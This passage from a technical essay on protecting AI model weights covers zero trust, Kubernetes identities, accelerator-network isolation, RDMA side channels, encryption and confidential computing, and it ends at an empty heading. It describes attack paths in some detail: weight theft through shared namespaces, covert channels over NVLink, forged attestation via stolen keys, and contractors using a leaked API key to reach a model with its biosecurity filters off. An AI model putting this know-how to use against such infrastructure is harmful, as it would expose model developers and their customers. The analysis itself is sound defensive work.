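In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the written safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The grades cover risk management as a whole, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

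### Where the scheme breaks

Software companies build and install their programs through automated pipelines, which need permission to change production systems. The easiest way to grant it is to save a key in the pipeline's settings, where it may stay for years. Anyone who can edit the pipeline can add a line that sends the key elsewhere, then use it without a managed laptop or a colleague's approval. OpenAI said in 2024 that it restricts who can create, see or start such pipelines.

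Storing no key at all is safer. The pipeline can exchange a signed token from the platform it runs on for a temporary credential. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* describes how customers can use this method, including for programs in Kubernetes. A hijacked pipeline can still get credentials while it runs, so changes to the pipeline also need review.

The scheduler is a more serious weakness because it decides which program runs under which identity. In Kubernetes, anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can generally start one under any of that namespace's service accounts, the identities that Kubernetes gives to programs. If research jobs and inference servers share a namespace, a researcher who is allowed to start jobs could start one with the inference server's permission to read weights. Mutual TLS would authenticate that job as the inference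 server, and the store would send it the weights.

Each permission looks harmless alone. SpecterOps' *Building a Mental Model for Kubernetes Security Research* (2026) likewise argues that the hard part of Kubernetes in general is understanding how components interact. The remedy is to put programs that can read weights in their own namespace, or preferably their own cluster, and to let only reviewed and signed programs run there. The scheduler for research jobs should have no permissions in that cluster.

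An intruder who controls the policy decision point can get past every enforcement point, because they all carry out its decisions. Control of the certificate authority is just as bad, because the intruder can issue a certificate in any program's name. A company can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve policy changes and sending logs to a system that the policy administrators can't alter. It can also restrict which names each authority may certify, so that the authority for research programs can't issue a certificate for an inference server. Google Cloud's *Federated workload identity at scale made easy with CA Service* describes such restrictions.

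These services also have to stay available. If the decision point fails and the store refuses every request, new inference servers can't start. If the store relies on recent decisions, the service keeps running, but somebody whose access has just ended may keep it a little longer. For weights, refusing is the better choice, and the operator should run several copies of the decision point so that the store rarely has to refuse.

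The last problem is the number of possible connections between services, which reaches 89,700 in a company with only 300 internal services. Basing rules on roles means people have fewer rules to write, but exceptions accumulate. OpenAI called exceptions vital in some cases, and Anthropic listed reducing its own exceptions as continuing work. CISA acknowledges that very small segments are hard to develop and maintain, and that larger ones are easier to manage but need closer monitoring.

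Tens of thousands of rules are too many to review usefully, but reviewers can look closely at the few dozen that open paths to model weights, give each exception an expiry date and delete rules that no traffic has used for months. Balaban suggests an automatic test that fails when someone opens a new path between internal systems, so that a person has to review the change before it takes effect.

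### A working key in the wrong hands

When possession of a key is enough to gain access, people can reach systems outside their assigned work. This happened at Anthropic in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model. They used it to reach models they weren't assigned to work on, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

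Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April, contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. Apparently no alarm had gone off during those weeks, although the use of a top model from a labelling platform should have looked odd.

Closing the flaw ended this incident. A more lasting remedy would replace such keys with short-lived credentials, each tied to one contractor, one device and the models that the contractor's task requires. The gateway would then refuse a request for Mythos Preview if the task didn't require that model, even if the credential were genuine. This would help less if the flaw were in the service that issues credentials, because the same flaw might let it issue the new ones improperly too.

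### What to do first

CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model (second version, April 2023) helps an organisation judge its progress in five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. Each area has four stages, from traditional to optimal. The model wasn't written for AI and doesn't put the areas in a strict order. CISA's 2025 guidance on microsegmentation, which belongs to the network area, gives more practical advice on the order of steps. CISA wrote this guidance mainly for US civilian agencies but invites anyone to use it, and planned a more technical second part.

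Under the guidance, an organisation chooses a system to isolate, finds out what that system depends on, decides on the rules and introduces them, then repeats these four phases for the next system. Before enforcing the rules, it can run them in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking anything. One agency that CISA worked with first separated broad areas, such as servers and users, then made finer divisions, starting with an easy system so that its staff could learn.

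A quiet week in permissive mode could miss connections that a training job may use only when a machine fails and its replacement has to load a checkpoint. The operator should provoke such a failure before enforcing the rules. The observed traffic will also include the connections of any intruder already inside, and an operator who approves every observed connection will approve those too.

CISA suggests that beginners may start with what is easy and leave critical systems until they have more experience. Balaban would start with the administrators of the most sensitive service, replacing their permanent keys with temporary, recorded sessions, then add workload identities, and then require servers to prove their condition before they join. For an AI company, Balaban's order seems better for people, because few employees need the weights and a mistake would inconvenience them without stopping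 a training run. CISA's caution seems to suit connections between machines better, because one missing rule can halt thousands of accelerators. New clusters are the exception, since they have no existing traffic to interrupt and can deny connections by default from the first day.

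## Separating tenants and jobs on the accelerator network

The identity checks described so far don't cover RDMA traffic, which carries most of the data accelerators exchange. On Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network, containers on one server share the same access to the network card unless the operator adapts the system, according to *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026). Without that change, nothing separates the containers' tenants on Slingshot.

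### Why a firewall doesn't help

To use RDMA, a program registers part of its memory with the network card and receives a key for it. It sends the key and the memory address to its partner, whose card can then read or write that memory directly. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) points out that anyone with a valid key and the address can do the same, without logging in again or involving the server's processor. An attacker with a stolen key could copy data very fast, and security software on the server would have nothing to record.

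A firewall between the servers would receive the packets but have very little time to inspect each one. Nvidia rates its ConnectX-8 network card at up to 800 gigabits per second, and NVLink in its GB200 generation at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. At 800 gigabits per second, a 4,096-byte packet takes about 41 nanoseconds to pass, and the next one follows immediately. Oracle, which rents out AI clusters, puts the delay through an InfiniBand switch at about 500 nanoseconds. A firewall that held each packet for 10 microseconds would add as much delay as 20 such switches. Stolen weights would also be hard to distinguish from gradients, because both are long runs of numbers.

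Operators therefore rely on short labels that network cards and switches can check in hardware as a packet passes. A label shows which group a packet belongs to, but not whether the sender has a good reason to send it.

### InfiniBand keys

In an InfiniBand network, a central controller called the subnet manager discovers every device and programs the cards and switches. It divides the network into partitions, and each data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks a member as full or limited. Any two members of a partition can communicate unless both are limited. The receiving card and the switch next to each server drop packets whose key isn't in their tables. A customer with full control of a server therefore can't join another partition just by changing the server's software.

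Every device also belongs to a default partition, because the subnet manager has to reach them all. Nvidia, the main maker of InfiniBand equipment, advises operators to make customers' machines limited members of this partition, so that they can contact the manager but not each other. Operators sometimes forget to do this. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. On one cluster, the operator had created a partition for the testers but left the default one open, so the testers could list 532 machines and endpoints, with names that identified other customers. On another, the testers' machines were full members of the default partition. The testers could see 80 machines but, oddly, couldn't run a basic connection test between their own four.

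The testers stopped after seeing names, so they didn't show that they could read another customer's memory. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these providers, but they found both faults with a standard diagnostic package that any customer could run.

Partition keys don't apply to the packets that configure the network itself. A separate 64-bit management key protects those, and a device that holds one ignores changes from anyone who doesn't present it. The operator of the second cluster above had set no management key. Many operators use one key for the whole network, so a key leaked from one device exposes all the others. Nvidia's software can create a different key for each port, but the operator has to switch this on. Oracle uses a separate key for each device and changes them daily. It also locks its customers' cards so that they can't send configuration packets.

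A management key can also lapse. If a device reports a wrong key and the subnet manager doesn't respond within a set period, the device drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An attacker who first disabled the manager could exploit this. The operator can set the period to infinity, but this makes it harder to recover when the manager fails.

The subnet manager assigns devices to partitions by a 64-bit hardware number, which Oracle found that a customer with full control of a server can change. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* calls faking this number "nearly impossible", but in its security guide Nvidia warns that an untrusted card may report a false number and recommends a fixed map of the network as the remedy. Oracle collects the numbers in the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which device belongs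 on which port. If a different device appears on a port, the manager disables only that port. Oracle has automated the map updates that each repair requires.

InfiniBand partitions do not separate tenants cryptographically, although Nvidia has written that they do. Its security guide describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that play no part in encryption, so anyone who can tap a cable can read the data and the keys in the packets. Nvidia concedes that operators underuse these features and now offers preset security profiles, which it claims cut set-up time from hours or days to minutes. Presets seem a sensible answer to the mistakes that Nanos and colleagues found, though the operator still has to choose the strict profile.

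### Virtual networks over Ethernet

On Ethernet, the usual way to separate many tenants is VXLAN. A switch or network card at the edge wraps each of a tenant's packets in a second packet, which carries a 24-bit number identifying that tenant's virtual network. A device at the far end unwraps the original packet and delivers it only to machines in the same virtual network. The 24 bits allow about 16.8 million networks, compared with roughly 4,000 for the older VLAN system. Switches use a companion protocol, EVPN, to exchange lists of the machines behind each switch. The wrapping typically adds 50 bytes, or about 1.2% for a 4,096-byte packet.

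VXLAN does not encrypt packets or sign the tenant number, so anyone who can send packets on the underlying network that carries the wrapped packets can write in any tenant's number. Operators therefore have to keep tenants off that network. Nanos and colleagues found storage systems set up so that customers could reach it, and some clusters whose ordinary, user-facing network had no virtual networks. EVPN adds another risk because a switch that announces false locations can draw traffic to the wrong place. Operators need to authenticate the switches to each other and never let a tenant log in to one.

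Oracle's Ethernet clusters also require a new server to authenticate itself before it can use the accelerator network. The server does this with 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network port. The switch then configures that port for the customer's cluster. The systems that decide whether to admit a server are on a different network, so a tenant can't attack them over the accelerator network. This resembles the policy decision and enforcement points of zero trust, except that the check happens only once, on admission.

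Ultra Ethernet, a newer design for AI clusters, ties isolation more closely to the job. A network card can have several endpoints, each assigned to one job, and an endpoint can communicate only with others that have the same job number. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* compares this to VXLAN and notes that a trusted service creates and ends the jobs. Anyone who controls that service can therefore control which endpoints communicate.

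### Rules on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) has its own processors, memory and operating system, so it can apply firewall rules outside the server's control. Nvidia's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?*, a marketing page from August 2026, recommends that clouds enforce isolation on the company's BlueField DPUs.

That works only if nobody can tamper with the DPU from the server. Nanos and colleagues explain that BlueField cards ship in a mode that trusts the server's administrator, who in a GPU cloud is often the tenant the rules are supposed to contain. This mode keeps a private link from the server to the DPU's processors, which an administrator can even use to install a new operating system on the card. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this link and found it open on at least one server.

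Wiping the server doesn't undo tampering with its DPU, because the card stores its software separately. The next tenant would get a freshly installed server with the previous tenant's software still on the card. Operators can switch BlueField cards to a stricter mode that closes the link, and should also reinstall the card's software between tenants.

Much of the traffic between accelerators also bypasses DPUs. Nvidia's reference design uses BlueField cards for outside connections and storage, while accelerators commonly exchange gradients through other, simpler cards. A rule on the DPU can stop a server from opening the checkpoint store, but it doesn't affect traffic through those other cards. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests moving the storage side of RDMA onto the DPU. It describes a potential benefit, which is that the DPU could issue memory keys that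 cover less memory and expire quickly.

### Partitions of NVLink

NVLink used to connect GPUs only within a server, but in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 it joins 72 GPUs across a whole rack. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that all 72 can communicate with each other by default. To divide a rack between two tenants, an operator can create NVLink partitions of, say, 36 GPUs each. The control software on the NVLink switches enforces the partitions, and Nvidia claims that no communication path exists between GPUs in different ones. There seems to be no public independent test of that claim on GB200 racks.

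Someone who gains control of the switches could redraw the partitions. The partitions cover only NVLink, so two tenants in one rack also need matching boundaries on the scale-out network and in storage. Oracle's *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud* describes creating both kinds of partition together when a customer starts a group of machines.

Changing the partitions interrupts work. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* advises operators to schedule a maintenance window and pause users' jobs. In its example, GPUs kept reporting the old partition number until the operator reset them. A cloud that moves tenants every few hours would lose a good deal of computing time this way.

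Nvidia suggests that many operators don't need more than one partition, because a service called IMEX can separate the jobs inside it. IMEX lets a GPU on one server use the memory of a GPU on another. Nvidia's *Slurm Workload Management* says that if the operator runs IMEX separately for each job, one user can't read the memory of another user's job on a different machine. But this separation depends on the driver, which is software on the server, so it suits colleagues who share a rack better than rival companies with full control of their machines.

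### Whole machines or racks for one tenant

The simplest method is to give each tenant entire servers or racks. Two customers then never share a GPU, a network card or an NVLink switch, so their separation inside the rack doesn't depend on a setting that could fail. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI developers that rent from neoclouds take whole physical clusters and generally give the provider only read access.

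Giving each customer whole racks leaves hardware idle. A customer who needs 40 GPUs and receives a rack of 72 leaves 32 unused, or 44%. A customer who needs 80 occupies two racks and leaves 64 unused. The provider could place the extra 8 GPUs in a shared rack, but the customer might not accept this because Nvidia notes that performance drops sharply when a job crosses from one NVLink group to another.

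Even a dedicated rack connects to shared switches, storage and management systems, and another tenant can attack through any of them. A previous tenant can also leave malicious code in the rack's firmware.

### What leaks between neighbours

The 2021 ReDMArk study found that RDMA's authentication was weak enough for attackers to work out memory keys and hijack connections, according to *Noisy Neighbor* (2025). *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a user without administrator rights on a server could insert packets into other users' connections on the same network card, and that the operating system's protections didn't apply.

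Much of the recent work concerns disruption rather than theft. A network card keeps track of connections in a small amount of fast memory, so a tenant who opens a great many can crowd out the others. *MTRDMA* (2026) reports that such an attack degraded a victim's performance by 94.5%, and that limiting how many connections and memory regions each tenant could create reduced the loss to 0.08%. The limits don't slow data transfer, because the software checks them only when a program sets up a connection. The system can handle 256 tenants, but it assumes that the operator manages the software environment in which their programs run. A tenant who rents a whole physical server controls that environment and could presumably remove the limits.

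NVLink can reveal what a neighbour is doing. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, tested a server with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. They used two sources of information: the delay when two programs compete for the same link, and built-in counters that record how much data crosses it. From the pattern of traffic on a shared machine, they could tell which of 18 applications another user was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.)

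In a second experiment, more troubling for cloud customers, Zhang and colleagues placed the attacker and the victim in separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, each with its own GPUs. The attacker installed an older driver that still gave access to the counters, and the victim didn't have to change anything. By watching the link between their GPUs, the attacker could identify which 3D character the victim was drawing, with an F1 score above 88%.

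Zhang and colleagues also built a hidden channel, in which a program on one GPU deliberately signals to a program on another. It carried 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take about seven years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than 4 milliseconds. These figures can't be carried over to a GB200 rack, because the P100 and V100 date from 2016 and 2017 and the researchers left the NVLink switches of later systems for future work. Restricting the counters would close one of the two sources.

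Sharing a single GPU is riskier than sharing a network. Rowhammer is an attack in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows beside them. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it works on the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card also found in clouds. *GPUBreach* (2026) used such flips on the same model to alter the tables that control which program may use which memory, which let an attacker read or change other users' data on the card. The researchers had switched off error correction, which repairs many flipped bits. In September 2026, *GPUThor* described stronger memory-access patterns aimed at GPUs with error correction on, including cards that tenants use in turns.

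These attacks target GDDR6 memory. The big accelerators in training clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory, so the results matter more for cheaper inference and development machines than for frontier training runs. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature is a fairly good defence. It gives each tenant a separate section of the memory, and *GPUHammer* found that this prevented its attack between tenants.

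Ordinary mistakes probably leak more than any of this. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues found that the access key behind their monitoring dashboard could read the logs and measurements of every tenant, including banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data covered NVLink traffic and project names, which Zhang's team would have had to infer. At several other providers, they broke out of a container through a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed. They gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine and didn't try to go further.

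### Encryption at line speed

Unlike the labels and partitions above, encryption hides the data from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch. The four main encryption methods for Ethernet differ in how far the protection extends and who holds the keys.

| Method | What it protects | Where the keys are | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One cable between neighbouring devices | The ports at both ends | Control of a switch, which handles the data unencrypted |
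| IPsec | The whole path between two machines | Each machine or its network card | Control of either machine |
| PSP | One connection between two network cards | The sender stores the connection's key; the receiving card recalculates it from a master key | Control of either machine, or theft of the master key |
| Ultra Ethernet's security layer | Traffic among the members of a job | The members' network cards | Control of any member |

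MACsec suits a cable that leaves the building. Inside a cluster, a packet that passes through three switches crosses four cables, so with MACsec the equipment has to encrypt and decrypt it four times. IPsec encrypts the packet once at the sender and decrypts it once at the receiver, but each machine normally stores separate keys for every partner. If 20,000 accelerators could all communicate with each other, every card might need keys for 19,999 partners, and the cluster would have about 200 million pairs.

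Google designed PSP to avoid this storage problem in its own data centres. The receiving card combines its master key with a number in each packet to recalculate the connection's key, so it doesn't need a table of keys for incoming traffic. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) proposes a similar method for a successor to part of IPsec. The July document is an early proposal from engineers at Huawei and China Mobile, not a standard. Recalculating keys saves memory but makes the master key much more valuable to a thief.

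The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group founded in 2023, included a security layer in the first version of its specification, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* dates to June 2025. The security layer borrows from IPsec and PSP, and a job can have its own encrypted group. Encryption is optional, so traffic on Ultra Ethernet equipment isn't necessarily encrypted. The older RDMA over Ethernet will also remain in use alongside Ultra Ethernet for some time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that no single method is enough and operators need several layers. That is reasonable for a cluster spread over several sites, where MACsec can protect the long cables and another method can protect the traffic between servers.

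MACsec encryption adds up to 32 bytes to a packet, which is only 0.8% of 4,096 bytes but would be 12.5% of a 256-byte packet. Its effect on speed is harder to judge because most public figures come from sellers. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* advertises a chip design that encrypts up to 1.6 terabits per second, twice the rate of the ConnectX-8. This makes it plausible that encryption can keep up with the network, but the claim covers only one component. An operator would want to know how much encryption lengthens a training step on thousands of machines, and independent measurements are hard to find.

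None of these methods protects NVLink, and InfiniBand relies on its access keys. Nvidia defends relying on keys by arguing that encrypting every byte can reduce speed.

### One trusted area, or checks inside it

Engineers disagree about whether to trust everything that has joined the fast network. Many clusters are set up this way today, often by default. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* relays a warning from the firm Lava Labs that these networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. But there is a serious argument for the arrangement. Every server in a training job holds part of the model, so an intruder who controls one can use its keys and read its part even if traffic inside the job is encrypted. Encryption would stop someone intercepting traffic at a switch or cable, but a company can also keep such people out with locked rooms and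 a separate network.

The drawback is that security depends entirely on the boundary. One forgotten default partition exposes the whole area, and RDMA leaves few records of what an intruder did. The company also has to reserve the hardware for one tenant or one level of secrecy, and sanitize it thoroughly before anyone else uses it.

Others want network cards and switches to verify who sends each packet, and researchers have built systems that do so. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes sRDMA, which uses programmable network cards to encrypt the data, and Bedrock, in which the switch forwards packets only from registered partners. Such checks limit an intruder on a server to the connections that the server's job needs. But the operator needs suitable cards and switches throughout the cluster, and a service that hands out keys. If that service is down when a broken machine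 is replaced, the whole job waits.

Guo and Tomlinson ask for zero trust and for a balance between security and performance, but they set no specific rule for the accelerator network.

The better choice depends mostly on who shares the network. For a company that trains its own model on its own cluster in one building, a single trusted area around the job seems defensible if the switches enforce the boundary and the company encrypts traffic on any cable that leaves the site. A cloud whose customers are strangers with full control of their servers can't reasonably trust what is inside its network. It needs partitions that the servers can't alter and a different management key for each device, and it has the strongest reason to use encryption. Inference is often easier to isolate than either. If a copy of the model fits in one rack, the operator can give that rack its own partition and block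 RDMA to every other rack with almost no loss of speed.

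## Hardware that protects weights from its own host

All the boundaries described so far depend on the company being able to trust the server that holds the weights. If an intruder takes over that server, network rules help much less, because an ordinary operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. On a rented virtual machine, the hypervisor, the software that shares one physical server among several customers, can read that memory too. During ordinary inference, the weights, prompt, answer and key-value cache are all unencrypted in the host's memory, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out.

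The same problem arises when someone else, such as a cloud provider, owns the machine. Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, would rather run a model on their own premises so that their data never leaves, but then the developer has to hand over the weights. Nvidia describes today's usual arrangement, in which developers keep the weights behind their own cloud service, as a compromise.

Confidential computing is meant to let a company run a program on a machine without the machine's administrator being able to read the program. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never receives. Intel's version for servers is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP, and each can protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's GPUs have had a matching mode since the Hopper generation, in which the CPU and GPU encrypt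 the data that passes between them and the GPU blocks the host from its memory.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the GPU's own memory sits behind an access barrier and is not encrypted, although Nvidia describes these workloads as "memory-encrypted". Leaving the memory unencrypted saves time because the GPU doesn't have to decrypt everything it reads, but anyone who managed to probe that memory directly could read the weights.

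### From encrypted file to encrypted answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for serving a model this way. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.) Before the service starts, the model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key. The process then has five steps:

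1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads, from the boot firmware to the inference program. Engineers call this a measured start. Changing one byte of the program changes its hash.
2. The program, now running in the protected area, generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the hashes and the public key. Certificates link the signature to the hardware's maker, so the host shouldn't be able to forge it.
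3. The program sends this document to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but can't open it.
4. The program fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in protected memory. On Nvidia's current GPUs, the protected virtual machine encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU.
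5. The customer's software can also check an attestation document, then encrypt the prompt so that only the protected program can read it. The program encrypts its answer before the answer leaves the protected area.

Encrypting the prompt and answer is optional. A provider can instead decrypt prompts at its own gateway, which still protects the weights but lets the provider read what customers write. With full encryption, the AI gateway described earlier can't screen the text, so the provider would have to move its filters into the protected program, making that program larger and harder to check.

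Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the same idea to Kubernetes. Each pod runs in its own small virtual machine and doesn't share the host's kernel. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the encrypted program itself, so the host never handles a readable copy. A policy inside the virtual machine blocks unauthorised commands from the host. A key broker releases the model's key only after checking evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

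This would help with the Kubernetes weakness described earlier, where a researcher can start a job under the inference server's identity. The job could still use that identity, but its software would have different hashes, so a properly configured broker would withhold the key.

Nvidia's design, now in its first general release, limits how GPUs can be shared. Every GPU in a server must run in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one must use all of them. The mode also doesn't support Multi-Instance GPU, the feature that stopped one tenant from attacking another's memory in the *GPUHammer* tests. A cloud operator therefore can't divide one GPU among customers and give each of them this protection.

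### What a valid attestation doesn't prove

Attestation shows which program is running, but the program may still have flaws. If a specially written prompt can make the inference software run an attacker's code, that code runs inside the protected area, where the weights are decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small program with as little outside code as possible, and source code that every party can inspect. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. Otherwise, someone who controls the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and the hardware would still attest to the altered program.

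A company has to remove a program's hashes from the key service's approved list as soon as it retires the program, a step that is easy to overlook. Suppose it finds a serious flaw in its inference software and installs a new version, but leaves the old hashes on the list. An intruder who controls the host can start the old version, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

The security of the weights also depends on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the key policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the protected hardware. A developer can instead run the service on its own machines, though it then has to build the service securely and connect it over an outside network. The strictest choice is to generate the key inside a TEE and never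 let it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand this. Keeping the key inside the TEE is awkward in practice because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they restart.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server has to load the weights. They also note that companies normally train models outside a TEE, so unencrypted copies exist before the protected service starts. A thief would look for those copies first, so the company has to destroy them or train inside protected hardware from the beginning.

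Nvidia also says its design doesn't correct flaws in the application or guarantee that the service stays available, since the operator can always switch the machine off. Applications have to secure their own network connections and storage, and they can't trust settings that Kubernetes passes to them unless the key broker delivered them in sealed form. Most physical attacks are out of scope, and Nvidia advises operators to put the servers in physically secure data centres.

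The NVLink switches are another gap. Yin and Wang ran confidential virtual machines for separate tenants on parts of an eight-GPU B300 server. Each tenant could verify the CPU's protection and the GPU's mode, but not the software that manages the switches or the routes it had programmed. So a tenant still has to trust the operator to configure the NVLink partitions correctly.

### What the protection costs

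Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on one server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They ran each job with protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. The figures below show the loss in tokens per second for serving and the extra time per step for training.

| Job | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen3-8B on one GPU | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
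| Serving Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU | Modified software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | About 1.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | Same | About 3% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | Same, but only 256 tokens out | About 14% |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights on eight GPUs | 16-bit numbers | 13% |
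| Training the same model on eight GPUs | 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The large slowdowns on a single GPU come mainly from the software. Normally the GPU copies each new token back to the CPU while it starts on the next one. In confidential mode the copy holds up the serving software, so the GPU sits idle between tokens. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the slowdown. With several GPUs, some of the slowdown comes from encrypting the links between them, which software can't fix. Short answers are slowed most, because reading the prompt generates a burst of encrypted traffic, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

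A 13% slowdown would stretch a 100-day training run to 113 days. That is a serious expense for a company whose clusters cost billions of dollars, though perhaps not an unreasonable one if a foreign intelligence service wants the weights.

Yin and Wang found larger losses, of 13% to 27%, when serving models on the newer B300. The GPU's arithmetic ran at 99.8% of its usual speed, so almost all of the loss came from moving data between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. A better loading program cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Most of their results come from single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

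These figures suggest that a company with good engineers can serve a model confidentially and lose a few per cent of its capacity, while one using standard software may lose a third. Nvidia claims up to 98% of normal performance, which is consistent with the well-tuned cases. Both research teams work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, but they published the bad results along with the good ones.

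All of these tests ran inside a single server. A large training job also has to send gradients between servers, and Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks RDMA straight into GPU memory. The data instead has to pass through both servers' CPUs on its way from one GPU to the other, over an encrypted channel that carried about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests. The fast network card described earlier can carry 100 gigabytes per second. In the hypothetical training job of 20,000 accelerators, each accelerator sent 3.8 gigabytes of gradients per step, which would take about 0.04 seconds at the card's full speed and almost 0.4 seconds through the encrypted channel.

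Whether that delay matters depends on how long a step takes and how much of the transfer the software can overlap with other work. Some large models also exchange other data between servers many times within a step, and their training would slow down more. Nobody seems to have published measurements of a confidential training run across thousands of accelerators.

A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let a network card and a GPU exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't yet support it. Nvidia advertises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack at close to normal speed, but a frontier training run needs many racks.

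### Reading protected memory from outside

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected memory, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a memory module and the server's motherboard. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. SecurityWeek reported that the parts for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but whoever runs the machine can already do that.

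Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches the memory can't read the data directly but can see when it repeats, and TEE.fail uses these patterns to work out secrets. Encryption that changes with every write, as in an older Intel design for consumer machines, would resist this. But the encryption is built into the processor, so a full fix needs new chips.

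TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). The hardware uses these keys to sign its statement about what software is running, so anyone who holds one can sign a false statement. TEE.fail used stolen keys to run AI workloads with no protection while still passing Nvidia's GPU attestation. In the five steps above, a key service that relied on such a statement would send the key to the weights to an unprotected machine.

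A thief might not have to enter the building where the model runs. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, the thief might be able to pass the check with a key taken from a server they bought, although they would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the service. The model's owner can make this harder by accepting only processors on a list of machines in buildings the owner knows and inspects.

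*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. A company that still accepts attestations from those chips should probably stop relying on them to protect its most valuable weights.

Intel and AMD published advisories in response to TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither intends to issue mitigations. Chipmakers commonly exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Cohere, which develops language models, designed its service to withstand a malicious host or a privileged insider, but its *Security Model* lists side channels and attacks needing deep physical access as remaining risks.

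Because of this exclusion, data centres have to rely on guards, locked racks and inspections to keep out anyone who could open a server and extract the chip's secrets. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. But the data centre's operator chooses the guards and technicians, and confidential computing was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the operator.

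This hardware gives a developer with its own guarded data centre useful protection against remote intruders and against administrators who never touch the machines. A developer who sends weights to a customer's premises gains less, because the customer has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the server. Nvidia promotes its design for both settings and promises "absolute IP protection from the host". That claim may be fair for an administrator who has only software access, but it is too strong for one who can physically tamper with the server.

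### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

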